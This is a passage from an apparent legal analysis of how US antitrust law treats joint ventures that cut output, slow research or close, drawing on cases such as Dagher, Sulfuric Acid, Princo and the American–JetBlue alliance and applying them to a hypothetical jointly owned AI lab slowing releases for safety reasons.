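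The published 2026 opinion is about expert evidence and adds little to the law on joint ventures. But the verdict shows that a jury may find a joint limit on output unlawful even after hearing the owners' reasons, and that losing can be expensive. The NFL's position was also weaker than Equilon's. Its teams own their television rights and once sold them separately, so the subscribers could describe the competition that the pooling agreement had removed. Texaco and Shell, by contrast, had no separate gasoline businesses left in the West that could compete.

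### Agreements to stop making sulfuric acid

The defendants in a Seventh Circuit case decided after *Dagher* had gone further than limiting distribution by paying competitors to stop production. Noranda and Falconbridge, two Canadian mining companies under common control, smelted nickel and copper. Canadian environmental rules required them to capture the sulfur dioxide from smelting, and they turned it into sulfuric acid. They could sell little of the acid in Canada, and it was costly to store, so in the 1980s they looked for buyers in the United States.

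Noranda and Falconbridge needed American distributors, and most of the firms with trucks and customers made acid themselves. The two companies signed contracts with several of these producers. Each producer agreed to cut back its production and distribute Canadian acid instead. It got an exclusive territory and a price low enough to make reselling more profitable than producing. Chemical companies that bought acid sued, claiming that these "shutdown agreements" were per se illegal restrictions on output.

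Judge Richard Posner disagreed. He wrote in *In re Sulfuric Acid Antitrust Litigation* (2012) that the agreements were a form of price fixing, but that they may also have made it possible for a cheaper supplier to enter the market. Without them, a glut of acid from both countries might have pushed the price so low that the Canadians would have stayed away. There was some evidence that Canadian competition helped customers, since one American producer had complained that the two companies' sales lowered prices by at least $10 to $15 a ton.

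The buyers relied on *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), in which large oil refiners had bought up small refiners' surplus gasoline to keep it off the market. Posner thought the cases differed because the refiners' only aim was to raise the price. In the acid case, Canadian acid replaced what the American plants had made. If a plant that made 100 tons a day closed and the Canadians shipped 120 tons in its place, customers would have more acid than before.

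In 1998 Noranda and Falconbridge also formed a joint venture with DuPont. The three companies pooled their acid and used DuPont's large American distribution network. The buyers called the venture spurious, partly because Noranda and Falconbridge had kept almost all of the assets it needed. Posner cited *Dagher* to show that calling a price-fixing agreement a joint venture does not protect it. But this venture had a legitimate purpose. It lowered the costs of transport and marketing, and the price of acid fell significantly after it began. The rule of reason therefore applied to its coordination of prices.

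This makes *Sulfuric Acid* useful to owners whose venture is less integrated than Equilon. It is less useful for defending a cutback, because the shutdown agreements were separate contracts and the venture was a way of selling more Canadian acid. Posner also did not hold that either arrangement was lawful. The buyers had refused to go to trial under the rule of reason, so nobody weighed the harm against the benefit.

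Posner didn't think *BMI* depended on a new "product". He called such talk "unnecessary and distracting" and said that ASCAP's blanket license was only a contract for marketing music. On his view, a venture's owners wouldn't have to name a product, but they would have to show that the restriction plausibly increased competition or brought some other economic benefit. That hardly helps a venture that makes nothing, unless its closure makes room for someone else, as the American plants made room for the smelters.

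He did, however, think it unwise to apply the per se rule to a new way of doing business, and he had never seen a case combine unwanted production with environmental rules and trade law in this way. The owners of any unusual venture could quote him, but a court might well decide that an agreement to produce less is not new.

### Car makers and pollution controls

The Justice Department once brought a case over an agreement to improve a product more slowly. The loss from such an agreement is harder to measure than a cut in basketball telecasts or tons of acid, which can be counted.

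In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American car makers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The companies had run a joint program on equipment to reduce air pollution from cars since the 1950s, sharing their patents without royalties. According to the complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, they had used the program to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment, and had agreed that none of them would install a new device until a date they had all accepted.

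The government alleged that the companies agreed in 1961 not to fit a device for crankcase fumes to cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some had been willing to. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the car makers found that they could meet the requirement for 1966.

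The companies settled before trial. Under the consent decree, which the court approved in October 1969, they agreed not to conspire to hold back pollution controls, to stop some exchanges of technical information, and to license certain patents without royalties. They did not admit breaking the law. New York City tried to intervene to oppose the settlement but failed.

A consent decree proves that the defendants accepted certain obligations, and the complaint behind it shows what the government was prepared to call illegal. Here the government treated slower improvement as a restraint of trade even though it did not accuse anyone of selling fewer cars. But the case never went to trial, so the judge did not decide whether the companies had delayed anything, whether the per se rule applied, or whether they could have justified their program. Innocent companies also settle, to avoid the cost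 of a trial or the risk of treble damages. Under the Clayton Act, a private plaintiff can use a judgment that the government won at trial as initial proof of a violation, but not a consent judgment that a court entered before hearing any testimony.

The car makers also had no joint company like Equilon. They pooled patents and research on one kind of equipment, but each went on designing and selling its own cars, so their program was more like a council of independent AI developers than a jointly owned lab. If the allegations were true, General Motors could have gained customers by selling a cleaner car, and it gave up that chance only because the others did too.

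### The disc technology that Sony shelved

Philips and Sony went a step further than the car makers and developed a product together. Their common standard for recordable compact discs had to include a way for the recorder to find its position on a blank disc. Philips had an analog method and Sony had a digital one. The engineers chose the Philips method because they thought Sony's was more prone to error. The companies then licensed the patents on the standard as a package.

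Princo, a Taiwanese disc maker, stopped paying for its license. Philips asked the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports, to keep Princo's discs out of the United States. Princo responded that Philips and Sony had agreed never to license the Sony method to anyone who wanted to build a competing disc. It argued that this was patent misuse, a defense that prevents an owner from enforcing the patent.

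In *Princo Corp. v. International Trade Commission* (2010), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled for Philips with all of its active judges sitting. Judge William Bryson wrote that the alleged agreement would not be patent misuse even if it existed and violated the antitrust laws, because Philips had not used the patents it was enforcing to impose the restraint. The court added that Princo had not shown harm to competition, because it had not proved that the Sony method would have become a workable rival. Bryson also noted that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason.

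Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, joined by one colleague. He regarded an agreement to suppress a rival technology as a serious restraint even when the companies had also done legitimate work together, and he would have put more of the burden on Philips to defend it. His concern is reasonable, because a shelved technology will usually look unpromising when nobody has spent money developing it, and a plaintiff may find it almost impossible to show what it would have become.

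*Princo* gives some support to a venture that picks one line of research and drops another. The support is weaker than it looks, because the main holding concerns a patent defense and the court never found that the alleged agreement was lawful. Philips and Sony also did what research ventures are supposed to do. They chose between two methods because a common standard needed only one, and they put recordable discs on sale. No judge in the case had to consider a venture that dropped both methods.

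### Lower volume, later release, slower research and closure

An "output restriction" can mean several different decisions, and some have more legal support than others. Owners have the strongest support when their venture keeps selling its product but makes less of it. The argument from price to quantity applies almost exactly, and Easterbrook's decision supports a full inquiry, at least for a venture as integrated as the NBA. No court has squarely extended *Dagher* to such a cut, but a court that refused would have to explain why the bakery may charge $5 but may not bake the number of loaves that sells at $5. Owners lose much of this protection if, like the colleges and the football teams, they restrict products or rights that still belong to them separately.

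Holding back a finished product is a slightly different decision. Any film studio chooses when to release its films, and the *Star Trek* example suggests that a venture may do the same, but Easterbrook used it only to make a point about the NBA. The films that four studios withheld from HBO for nine months offer little guidance, because they belonged to the studios rather than to their venture. If a jointly owned AI lab finished a model and waited six months to release it, its owners would have to rely mostly on the general logic of *Dagher*. That logic should spare them the per se rule if the lab is a legitimate joint venture and they have no competing models of their own. If they do have competing models, customers could allege that the delay was meant to protect those models.

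The argument from price to quantity starts to fail when it is applied to slower research. The bakery's price determines how many loaves it sells today, but not how soon its owners will develop a better loaf. They could charge $4 whether they experiment every week or never experiment again. A court that protects a venture's price has therefore arguably protected its volume too, but not its pace of research.

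Owners would have to argue instead that every firm sets its own research budget and that choosing projects is as much a part of running a business as setting prices. *Princo* supports that argument for a choice between projects. A 1984 federal statute also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to genuine joint research ventures. But judges and Congress have been generous to joint research because they expect it to produce more research, or the same research for less money. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agreement to do less research overall. The government has already challenged such an agreement among separate firms, in its complaint against the car makers.

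Closure has the least support, though this depends on what closes. A venture that shuts the most expensive of its five plants has at most reduced its output, and may not have done so if the other four can fill the orders. The sulfuric acid agreements suggest that courts may tolerate the end of one firm's production when cheaper production replaces it. Neither example covers a venture that stops all production without a replacement when it could still have sold its product at a profit.

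No court appears to have applied *Dagher* to a venture that chose to make nothing. Such cases must be rare, since few owners pay for a business they want to leave idle, and usually nobody has a reason to sue when a joint venture closes because it is losing money. If one arose, the venture's history would probably matter. Owners who had run a working business for years could at least show that it was once real. If the venture had never made anything, a plaintiff would call it a sham, which *Dagher* does not protect.

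The owners' promises not to compete would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts enforce such promises because they protect a working business from competition by its own owners. If the bakers close the shared bakery but still hold each other to a promise not to bake, the promise no longer protects any bakery, and a court could easily see it as an ordinary agreement between two competitors to keep bread off the market.

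## How a venture's output cut is judged under the rule of reason

Owners whose venture escapes the per se rule can still lose under the rule of reason, though few plaintiffs get past its first step. American Airlines and JetBlue lost such a case in 2023 after agreeing to decide together which flights to offer in the northeastern United States.

### Two airlines with one timetable

In July 2020 American, the largest airline in the world, announced an alliance with JetBlue, a smaller airline known for undercutting its bigger rivals. On most of their routes to and from Boston and New York, the two jointly decided which of them would fly, when, and in what size of aircraft. Each still set its own fares, but they shared revenue so that neither would care whose plane a passenger took. Texaco and Shell had similar incentives at Equilon, but they had moved their businesses into one company, whereas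 American and JetBlue only signed contracts.

The Justice Department, six states and the District of Columbia sued in September 2021. They thought parts of the alliance were close to per se illegal but chose to argue under the rule of reason. After a month-long trial, Judge Leo Sorokin held the alliance unlawful in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc* (2023).

A plaintiff can prove harm directly by showing that customers already get less, pay more or receive worse service. Sorokin treated each pair of cities as a separate market. He found that one partner had left the route to the other in at least thirteen markets involving New York's LaGuardia airport. American stopped flying between Boston and LaGuardia, for example, so travelers who wanted a nonstop flight could choose only JetBlue or Delta. Where both partners still flew, they spread out their departures and no longer competed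 for passengers who wanted to leave at the same time. Total flights or seats fell in some of these markets. Sorokin did not require proof that fares had risen.

He also counted the end of competition between the two airlines as a harm in itself. This is more controversial because every joint venture between rivals ends some competition between them, so a plaintiff could use the same reasoning against almost any venture. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported American on appeal, objected that Sorokin had confused the loss of a competitor with a loss of competition.

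The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, affirmed without settling that dispute. Judge William Kayatta (2024), in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc*, wrote that the finding of reduced output was enough. American argued that a cut by two partners proves little if other airlines make up for it. In its final appeal brief, it cited figures that it said showed more seats on two busy routes that one partner had left. Kayatta refused to consider these figures, which may have been American's best evidence, because American had not produced them at trial.

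American asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a plaintiff must show that prices rose or output fell across the whole market. Sauer, Slater and colleagues replied for the government in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that the question did not arise, because Sorokin had found that total capacity fell. The Court declined to hear the case on 30 June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Airlines Group Inc. v. United States*.

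The government's lawyers also distinguished *Dagher*, where the dealers challenged what a venture did after its formation, from this case, where the plaintiffs challenged the alliance itself. That distinction could help a venture like Equilon. If a plaintiff accepts the venture and attacks only its later decision to produce less, that decision did not cause the loss of competition between the parents, so the plaintiff would presumably need evidence about what happened to customers.

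### What outsiders can replace

A plaintiff who lacks such evidence can try to prove harm indirectly by defining the market, showing that the owners have power in it, and offering some reason to think the restraint hurts competition. Courts usually begin with the owners' market share, but they can infer little from it unless they also know how much other sellers can increase output.

The Cournot model, a standard one in economics, illustrates this. Each firm chooses its quantity, taking the others' quantities as given. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the total number of units on sale, and each unit costs $10 to make.

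A firm that sells q units while its rivals sell R in total earns (90 − R − q)q, which is largest when 2q = 90 − R. If there are n identical firms, R is (n − 1)q, so each firm sells 90/(n + 1). Three firms therefore sell 22.5 units each. If two of them combine, the resulting two firms sell 30 each.

| Market | Partners' sales | Outsider's sales | Total sales | Price | Partners' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
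| Three rivals | 45 | 22.5 | 67.5 | $32.50 | $1,012.50 |
| Two of the three combine | 30 | 30 | 60 | $40.00 | $900.00 |
| Two rivals, no outsider | 60 | none | 60 | $40.00 | $1,800.00 |
| The only two combine | 45 | none | 45 | $55.00 | $2,025.00 |

When two of the three firms combine, they sell 15 fewer units and the outsider sells 7.5 more, replacing half of the cut. The partners' combined profit is $112.50 lower than when they were rivals, while the outsider's profit rises from $506.25 to $900. When the only two firms in a market combine, they also sell 15 fewer units, but no outsider replaces those units, and their combined profit rises by $225.

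The outsider thus protects buyers mainly by making the restriction unprofitable. If the partners restrict output anyway, perhaps for an innocent reason, buyers still pay $7.50 more per unit. Even if combining cut the partners' unit cost from $10 to zero, the price would be $36.67, which is higher than the $32.50 that three rivals charged.

The result also depends on the outsider being able to expand. Suppose it cannot make more than 22.5 units. The two partners then do best by selling 33.75 units, which lowers total sales to 56.25 and raises the price to $43.75. Their joint profit is about $1,139, so the same restriction is now profitable.

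American and JetBlue operated in a market that is hard to enter. An airline that wants to grow at LaGuardia or Kennedy needs both gates and slots. Slots are federal permissions to take off or land at a particular time, and they rarely become available. The alliance and Delta together held 84 percent of the slots at those two airports. The partners themselves had a little over 30 percent of capacity there, or about 25 percent if Newark is included, and Sorokin found that they could influence fares. Shares of that size might not mean much in a trade that anyone can enter, and Sorokin contrasted the airlines with two auto repair shops in a county that has dozens of others.

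### Ventures in beer and gasoline

Outsiders may also be able to expand but choose not to. In June 2008 the brewers SABMiller and Molson Coors combined their American businesses in a joint venture called MillerCoors. In *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (2017), the economists Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg used retail scanner data from before and after the deal and found that MillerCoors and its largest competitor, Anheuser-Busch, both raised prices abruptly.

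Some price increase is normal when two rivals combine, even if every remaining firm acts independently. Miller and Weinberg therefore estimated how beer drinkers respond to prices and calculated what independent firms would have charged after the deal. Actual prices were 6 to 8 percent higher than that, and markups were 17 to 18 percent higher. This suggests that Anheuser-Busch followed the venture's price increase when it could have taken the venture's customers. The comparison is with a simulated market, so its accuracy depends on the demand estimates.

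Weinberg had found a milder effect in *Efficiencies Brewed* (2015), written with Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken. They compared regions where the venture changed the market by different amounts. On average, greater concentration raised prices by about 2 percent, but brewing Coors closer to its customers saved on shipping, which lowered prices by almost as much. The two findings are compatible because a comparison between regions can't detect an increase that happened everywhere at once, which is the kind Miller and Weinberg measured.

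The evidence on Equilon is weaker. In *Energy Markets* (2004), Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated how eight combinations of oil companies had affected wholesale gasoline prices, including Equilon and its eastern counterpart, Motiva. The GAO subtracted the cost of crude oil from the price and adjusted for inventories, refinery use and some supply disruptions. It concluded that six of the eight combinations had raised prices, by about 2 cents a gallon on average.

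The FTC, which had reviewed these deals, rejected the study. It argued that the GAO had left out many other influences on gasoline prices and had measured concentration across large regions that did not match the markets where the companies competed. The FTC was defending its own record, but its objections are reasonable, since a 2-cent effect is easy to confuse with the effect of a refinery fire or a new fuel standard. Even if the GAO was right, its average is far below the 40 cents by which Equilon raised its prices in Los Angeles. The *Dagher* dealers would have needed much more specific evidence to win under the rule of reason.

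### Benefits, alternatives and balancing

The stronger a plaintiff's proof of harm, the more the owners have to prove to justify their restraint. American and JetBlue argued mainly that together they could compete better with Delta. Neither court accepted this argument, because the Sherman Act protects competition for the benefit of customers, and customers do not automatically gain when two rivals grow stronger by no longer competing with each other.

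American also claimed that the alliance had produced nearly 50 new nonstop routes and more frequent flights on over 130. New flights would have been a benefit, but Kayatta noted that American supported these numbers only with its own slide decks and charts. The partners had taken planes from other parts of the country, and they had planned some of the growth before the alliance existed. Air travel was also recovering from the pandemic. American complained that it could not be expected to disprove every other explanation. Sauer and colleagues answered that American only had to show that the benefits came from the alliance.

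The one plausible benefit left was that frequent fliers could earn and use rewards on both airlines. But American already had a looser agreement with Alaska Airlines on the West Coast, under which the two airlines sold seats on each other's flights and shared some revenue without coordinating capacity. Sorokin concluded that a similar agreement with JetBlue would have been a less restrictive way to give frequent fliers the same benefit.

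If there is no less restrictive way to achieve the benefit, Sorokin held, the court may still have to weigh the harm against the benefit. The airlines argued that the plaintiff should simply lose then. Sorokin thought this would produce absurd results, because a trivial benefit would excuse even a serious harm if there were no other way to get it. Courts try to avoid this weighing, and he didn't need to do it, but he added that the airlines would have lost overwhelmingly if he had.

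He also described ventures he might have approved. Two airlines could jointly fund research that neither could afford alone, such as work on better pilot training, or expand a terminal to make room for more flights. They might then reasonably agree to keep the research to themselves or not to lease the new gates to competitors for a while. In both examples, the restraint protects an investment that gives customers something new.

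American and JetBlue had no such investment to protect, and Sorokin described their decision to stop competing as the "core" of their relationship. By "core" he meant the main purpose of an agreement between two airlines that still had their own businesses, not a core activity in *Dagher*'s sense.

The government also distinguished an older case, in which two aircraft makers jointly developed the F-18 fighter and agreed which of them would sell which version. It argued that their agreement covered only products the venture had created, whereas American and JetBlue restricted flights they had already been selling.

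According to the federal agencies' withdrawn guidelines on collaborations, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), customers might gain from goods that are cheaper, more valuable or quicker to reach the market. A venture that sells less or deliberately takes longer can rarely claim low prices or speed, so its owners would have to show that they are making something more valuable.

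### When partners do less research

Owners of a research venture might argue that they will discover more together than apart, even if they sell less in the meantime. This is sometimes true, and *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, shows when.

In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do to lower their production costs, then compete by choosing quantities. Some of what each firm learns leaks to the other, and the spillover, β, measures how much. If β is 0.2, research that cuts one firm's unit cost by $1 also cuts its rival's by 20 cents.

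Suppose demand is again P = 100 − Q and each unit costs $10 before any research. A firm has to spend 5x² dollars to lower its own unit cost by x dollars, so each further saving is more expensive than the last. If the firms decide separately, each chooses

x = 90(2 − β) / [45 − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose their research together to maximize their joint profit, but still compete for customers afterward, each chooses

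x = 90(1 + β) / [45 − (1 + β)²].

| Spillover | Research decided | Research by each firm (x) | Unit cost after research | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 3.78 | $5.46 | $36.97 |
| 0.2 | Together | 2.48 | $7.02 | $38.02 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 2.52 | $5.46 | $36.97 |
| 0.8 | Together | 3.88 | $3.02 | $35.34 |

When little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, the firm does research partly to take the rival's customers. Partners who share in both firms' profits count the rival's loss as their own, so they do about a third less research than separate firms would, and buyers pay more. When most discoveries leak, the rival gets much of the benefit of a firm's research. Partners count that benefit too, so they do about 50% more research than separate firms would. Cooperation reduces research when β, the share that leaks, is below one half, increases it when β is above one half,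 and doesn't change it when β is exactly one half.

A jointly owned business might combine its owners' sales as well as their research. In the low-spillover case, each partner's research would then recover slightly, to 2.80, but the price would jump to about $53 because the partners would have no competitors left.

So a court can't assume that a research venture will increase research. It would need to know how easily the owners could otherwise learn from each other, which depends on things like patents, secrecy and how often staff change employers. The model covers only research that lowers costs and leaves out benefits and dangers to anyone except the two firms and their customers. It shows that partners may slow their research for profit alone, without any concern for safety.

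There is also some evidence that firms use research ventures to collude. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Michelle Sovinsky and Eric Helland examined American ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the Justice Department made it easier for the first member of a cartel to confess and escape prosecution. The new policy made collusion riskier without making joint research less useful, so it should not have affected firms that joined ventures only for the research. Yet Sovinsky and Helland estimated that it lowered the probability of joining by 34 percent among telecommunications firms, 33 percent among makers of computers and semiconductors, and 27 percent among oil refiners.

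They did not observe any collusion directly, and these industries changed in other ways during the 1990s. But Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts reached a compatible result by another method in *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2014). They looked at whether members of research ventures lost market share, as colluding firms tend to do when they restrict their sales and outsiders expand. In the earlier example with three rivals, the two that combined fell from two thirds of the market to half. They found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to large networks of overlapping ventures. Ventures between firms that did not compete seemed to make those firms more efficient. A judge who had read these studies would probably look harder at a research venture whose owners were each other's main rivals.

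### Safety as a reason to restrict competition

A venture's owners may want to limit output for safety reasons unrelated to costs or profits. The main obstacle to a safety defense is *Professional Engineers*, the 1978 case about competitive bidding and public safety. The engineers' society had a code of ethics that forbade its 69,000 members to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had selected an engineer. The trial court did not decide whether price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not have to.

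Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, thought the defense confirmed that the ban was harmful, since the ban could protect the quality of engineers' work only by keeping their fees up. He explained that the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition improves safety and quality as well as price, because customers can choose among sellers. Courts may not reconsider that judgment for one industry, and they could not limit an exception to engineers. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

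Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but would have left open whether a profession could ever rely on benefits other than competition. A medical association that sets minimum standards for certification, for example, may reduce the number of doctors and still do something important. But he thought the engineers would have lost even if quality counted, because their rule was much too broad. It barred a client from getting prices from several engineers even after giving each of them complete information about the project.

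A venture's owners could try to avoid the precedent by describing safety as part of their product's quality, since courts accept better quality as a benefit to competition. In the two-firm model, the safer product would have to be worth at least $30 more to every buyer to avoid leaving buyers worse off. When the only two sellers combine, sales fall from 60 to 45 and the price rises from $40 to $55. If the combined firm's product is also worth $30 more to every buyer and costs no more to make, demand becomes P = 130 − Q, and the firm sells 60 units at $70 each. Buyers then pay $30 more than they did before the firms combined, which matches the extra value they receive.

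The quality argument is stronger for a venture than it was for the engineers. Stevens accepted that a single customer might reasonably care more about quality than price, and that a single engineer might refuse to name a fee before understanding the job. He objected to the engineers' society imposing this preference on every customer. A venture that delays its own product for more testing looks like the cautious engineer as long as customers can buy from someone else, but more like the society if all the serious suppliers own the venture.

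In a footnote, Stevens noted that courts had upheld some restrictions on how sellers market a product when the purpose was to protect the public from harm and the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect. The second condition limits how much the footnote helps a venture defend an output cut. The case he cited also involved a single company that wanted its professional hair products sold only to professionals, rather than an agreement between competitors to sell less.

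Owners could add that customers want them to be careful. The NCAA relied on its fans' preferences in *Alston*, but it failed to show that all of its limits on compensation had much to do with what fans wanted. A venture would need better evidence, such as customers who chose its product because of the extra testing. That evidence could also weaken its case, because if customers will pay for caution, a single firm can profit from it without an agreement between rivals. The owners might answer that customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. A plaintiff would then propose joint testing with published results as a less restrictive alternative.

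In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a more generous view of social benefits. The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to decide together how much to offer students whom more than one of them had admitted. The court ordered the trial court to conduct a full rule-of-reason inquiry and to take seriously MIT's claim that the agreement opened these universities to poorer students. But poorer students were among the universities' customers, so MIT could describe its social aim as giving customers more choice. It would be much harder to make that argument about protecting people who never buy the product.

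Those people are the main concern of anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but their interests are the hardest to count under the rule of reason. In the example of the safer product, the $30 improvement counted because buyers were willing to pay for it. If the same improvement protected only bystanders, demand would not change, and a court that looked only at this market would see sales fall from 60 to 45 with no offsetting benefit.

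The engineers' case also involved bystanders, since a bridge can collapse on people who did not hire its designer. Stevens mentioned harm "to the public at large" and was not persuaded. Felstead has suggested that a court could distinguish a global catastrophe from a collapsed bridge by its scale, but the court would need to explain why scale changes the legal question of what harms competition. The owners would also have trouble proving the benefit of avoiding a rare disaster, because that benefit is almost always a prediction, and Sorokin gave predictions less weight than the airline alliance's actual short-term effects.

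Antitrust specialists disagree about how much room existing law leaves AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, presents a group of specialists' views on whether such companies need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several thought the ordinary rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation. One objected that this would invite courts to trade competition for safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and which the agencies are not qualified to do. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

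Stevens answered that an industry with special problems should ask Congress for an exemption. Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution for AI, though the least likely in the near term. If a statute required developers to stop when a model passed a capability threshold, those that stopped would be obeying the law, and nobody could plausibly call that a conspiracy.

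## What the law asks when the venture is formed

In *Dagher*, the Court protected a venture that regulators had cleared and whose formation the dealers did not contest. The owners of a joint AI lab can't assume that plaintiffs will accept its formation. A plaintiff who doubts that a court will condemn the lab's slow pace can argue instead that the owners had no right to combine.

### Merger law and the waiting period

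Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions of stock or assets that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the government can challenge an acquisition before prices rise or research slows. The section applies when developers give their chips, staff and money to a joint corporation in exchange for its shares, because they are acquiring stock.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to large deals to notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait, usually for 30 days. In 2026 the duty generally begins at $133.9 million, a small sum for a company that buys AI chips in bulk. If either agency has doubts, it can demand more documents, which often delays a deal by many months. The first filing must include documents in which directors or officers discuss the deal's effect on competition, so the agencies would see early in their review any board memo explaining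 that the venture will let its owners stop racing one another.

Whether the parents must file depends partly on the venture's legal form. If they set up a corporation, each parent that receives enough stock must file, but in a limited liability company only a parent entitled to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets when the business closes, must do so. Under today's rules Shell, with 56 percent of Equilon, would have to file and Texaco would not. Four developers with a quarter each might not have to file. They would gain little from avoiding the filing, since Section 7 applies anyway and the agencies can learn of the venture from the news.

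Developers that do have to file must keep competing while they wait. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty over FTC allegations that two of them had taken control of the third before the waiting period ended, in part by halting its drilling of new wells in Utah. Developers that suspended their training runs as soon as they signed a deal would invite the same accusation.

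Under the 1976 Act, an agency that takes no action during the waiting period can still sue later. In 1957, the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had violated Section 7 by buying General Motors stock nearly four decades earlier. A lab that looked harmless when its owners founded it could therefore be sued once it began to withhold something customers wanted.

### Two chemical companies and one plant

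The leading case on joint ventures under Section 7 concerned sodium chlorate, a chemical used to bleach wood pulp for paper. Pennsalt Chemicals made it in Oregon, and Olin Mathieson sold some of it in the southeastern states as Pennsalt's agent. Two other producers had more than 90 percent of sales in that region. In 1960 Pennsalt and Olin formed Penn-Olin, which they owned equally, to build a plant in Kentucky.

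The government sued, although the venture had added a producer to a market that badly needed one. The trial judge ruled for the companies because he thought it improbable that both would have built plants of their own. In *United States v. Penn-Olin Chemical Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court held that he should also have considered whether one company might have built a plant alone while the other stayed "at the edge of the market, continually threatening to enter". That threat might have kept prices down. The judge then found that neither company would have built alone. The government lost when an evenly divided Supreme Court let that finding stand in 1967, but the Court did not overturn the legal theory it had accepted in 1964.

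A plaintiff wouldn't need that theory against developers that already compete. It matters more for a parent that could train frontier models but doesn't yet, such as a cloud company that contributes data centers. *Penn-Olin* also gives the owners an argument, because it requires the court to compare the venture with what each parent would have done without it. Two bakers who could never have bought the oven separately don't reduce competition by buying it together. Frontier developers would have to show that none of them could afford the next model alone, which would be hard if their joint lab planned to spend less on training than they already spend.

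The Court gave trial judges a long list of other factors to consider, including the "reasons and necessities" for the venture's existence. Owners could raise safety under that factor, but most of the list concerns market power.

### Eight imaginary developers

The 2023 Merger Guidelines explain how the Justice Department and the FTC judge market power, and the agencies kept them after the administration changed in 2025. The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of all the firms' squared market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market.

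Suppose eight developers have shares of 25, 20, 15, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent, which gives an index of 1,650. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* combine, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*².

| Shares that combine | Venture's share | Rise in HHI | New HHI | Presumed illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10% | 50 | 1,700 | No |
| 10 and 5 | 15% | 100 | 1,750 | No |
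| 15 and 10 | 25% | 300 | 1,950 | Yes |
| 25 and 20 | 45% | 1,000 | 2,650 | Yes |
| 25, 20, 15 and 15 | 75% | 4,150 | 5,800 | Yes |

The two ventures that fall outside the presumption are too small to slow AI down, because developers with 85 or 90 percent of the market would continue without them. A venture large enough to control the industry's pace would exceed the thresholds many times over.

The shares in the table are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on because a developer may be first in revenue, third in users and fifth in computing power. The guidelines also don't bind courts, and the owners could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that outsiders were catching up so quickly that today's shares meant little. The owners might also train a model together but keep selling separate products based on it. The table would then overstate how much competition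 for customers they had given up, though they would still have stopped competing in training.

### A statute for joint research

Congress has treated joint research more leniently than merger law treats large combinations. A 1984 statute guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended it to joint production. The combined law is now called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*.

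The statute's definition of "joint venture" is much wider than *Dagher*'s. It covers "any group of activities" by two or more persons for purposes that include experiments, prototypes, production and the exchange of research information. The members don't need to pool capital or set up a company. A council of separate labs that ran safety tests together could qualify, even though a court applying *Dagher* would see it as similar to the Maricopa doctors.

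If a venture fits the definition, courts must apply the rule of reason under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. They must consider competition in research and development as well as in finished products, and they may also consider worldwide capacity. Counting capacity abroad would help American owners whose strongest remaining competitors were in China.

To get the second protection, the members must notify the Justice Department and the FTC, within 90 days of signing their agreement, of who they are and what the venture is for. Once the government publishes a short notice, anyone who wins a suit over conduct within the scope of the notification recovers actual damages with interest, rather than three times the damages. For their year of overcharging, the two bakers would owe about $310,250, plus interest and legal costs, instead of $930,750. A defendant can also recover its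 legal costs from a plaintiff who sues frivolously.

The notice is not an approval, and the government can still sue. The statute also excludes a list of activities from both protections. Exclusion doesn't make an activity illegal, but the parents have to rely on cases such as *Dagher* instead of the statute's guarantees.

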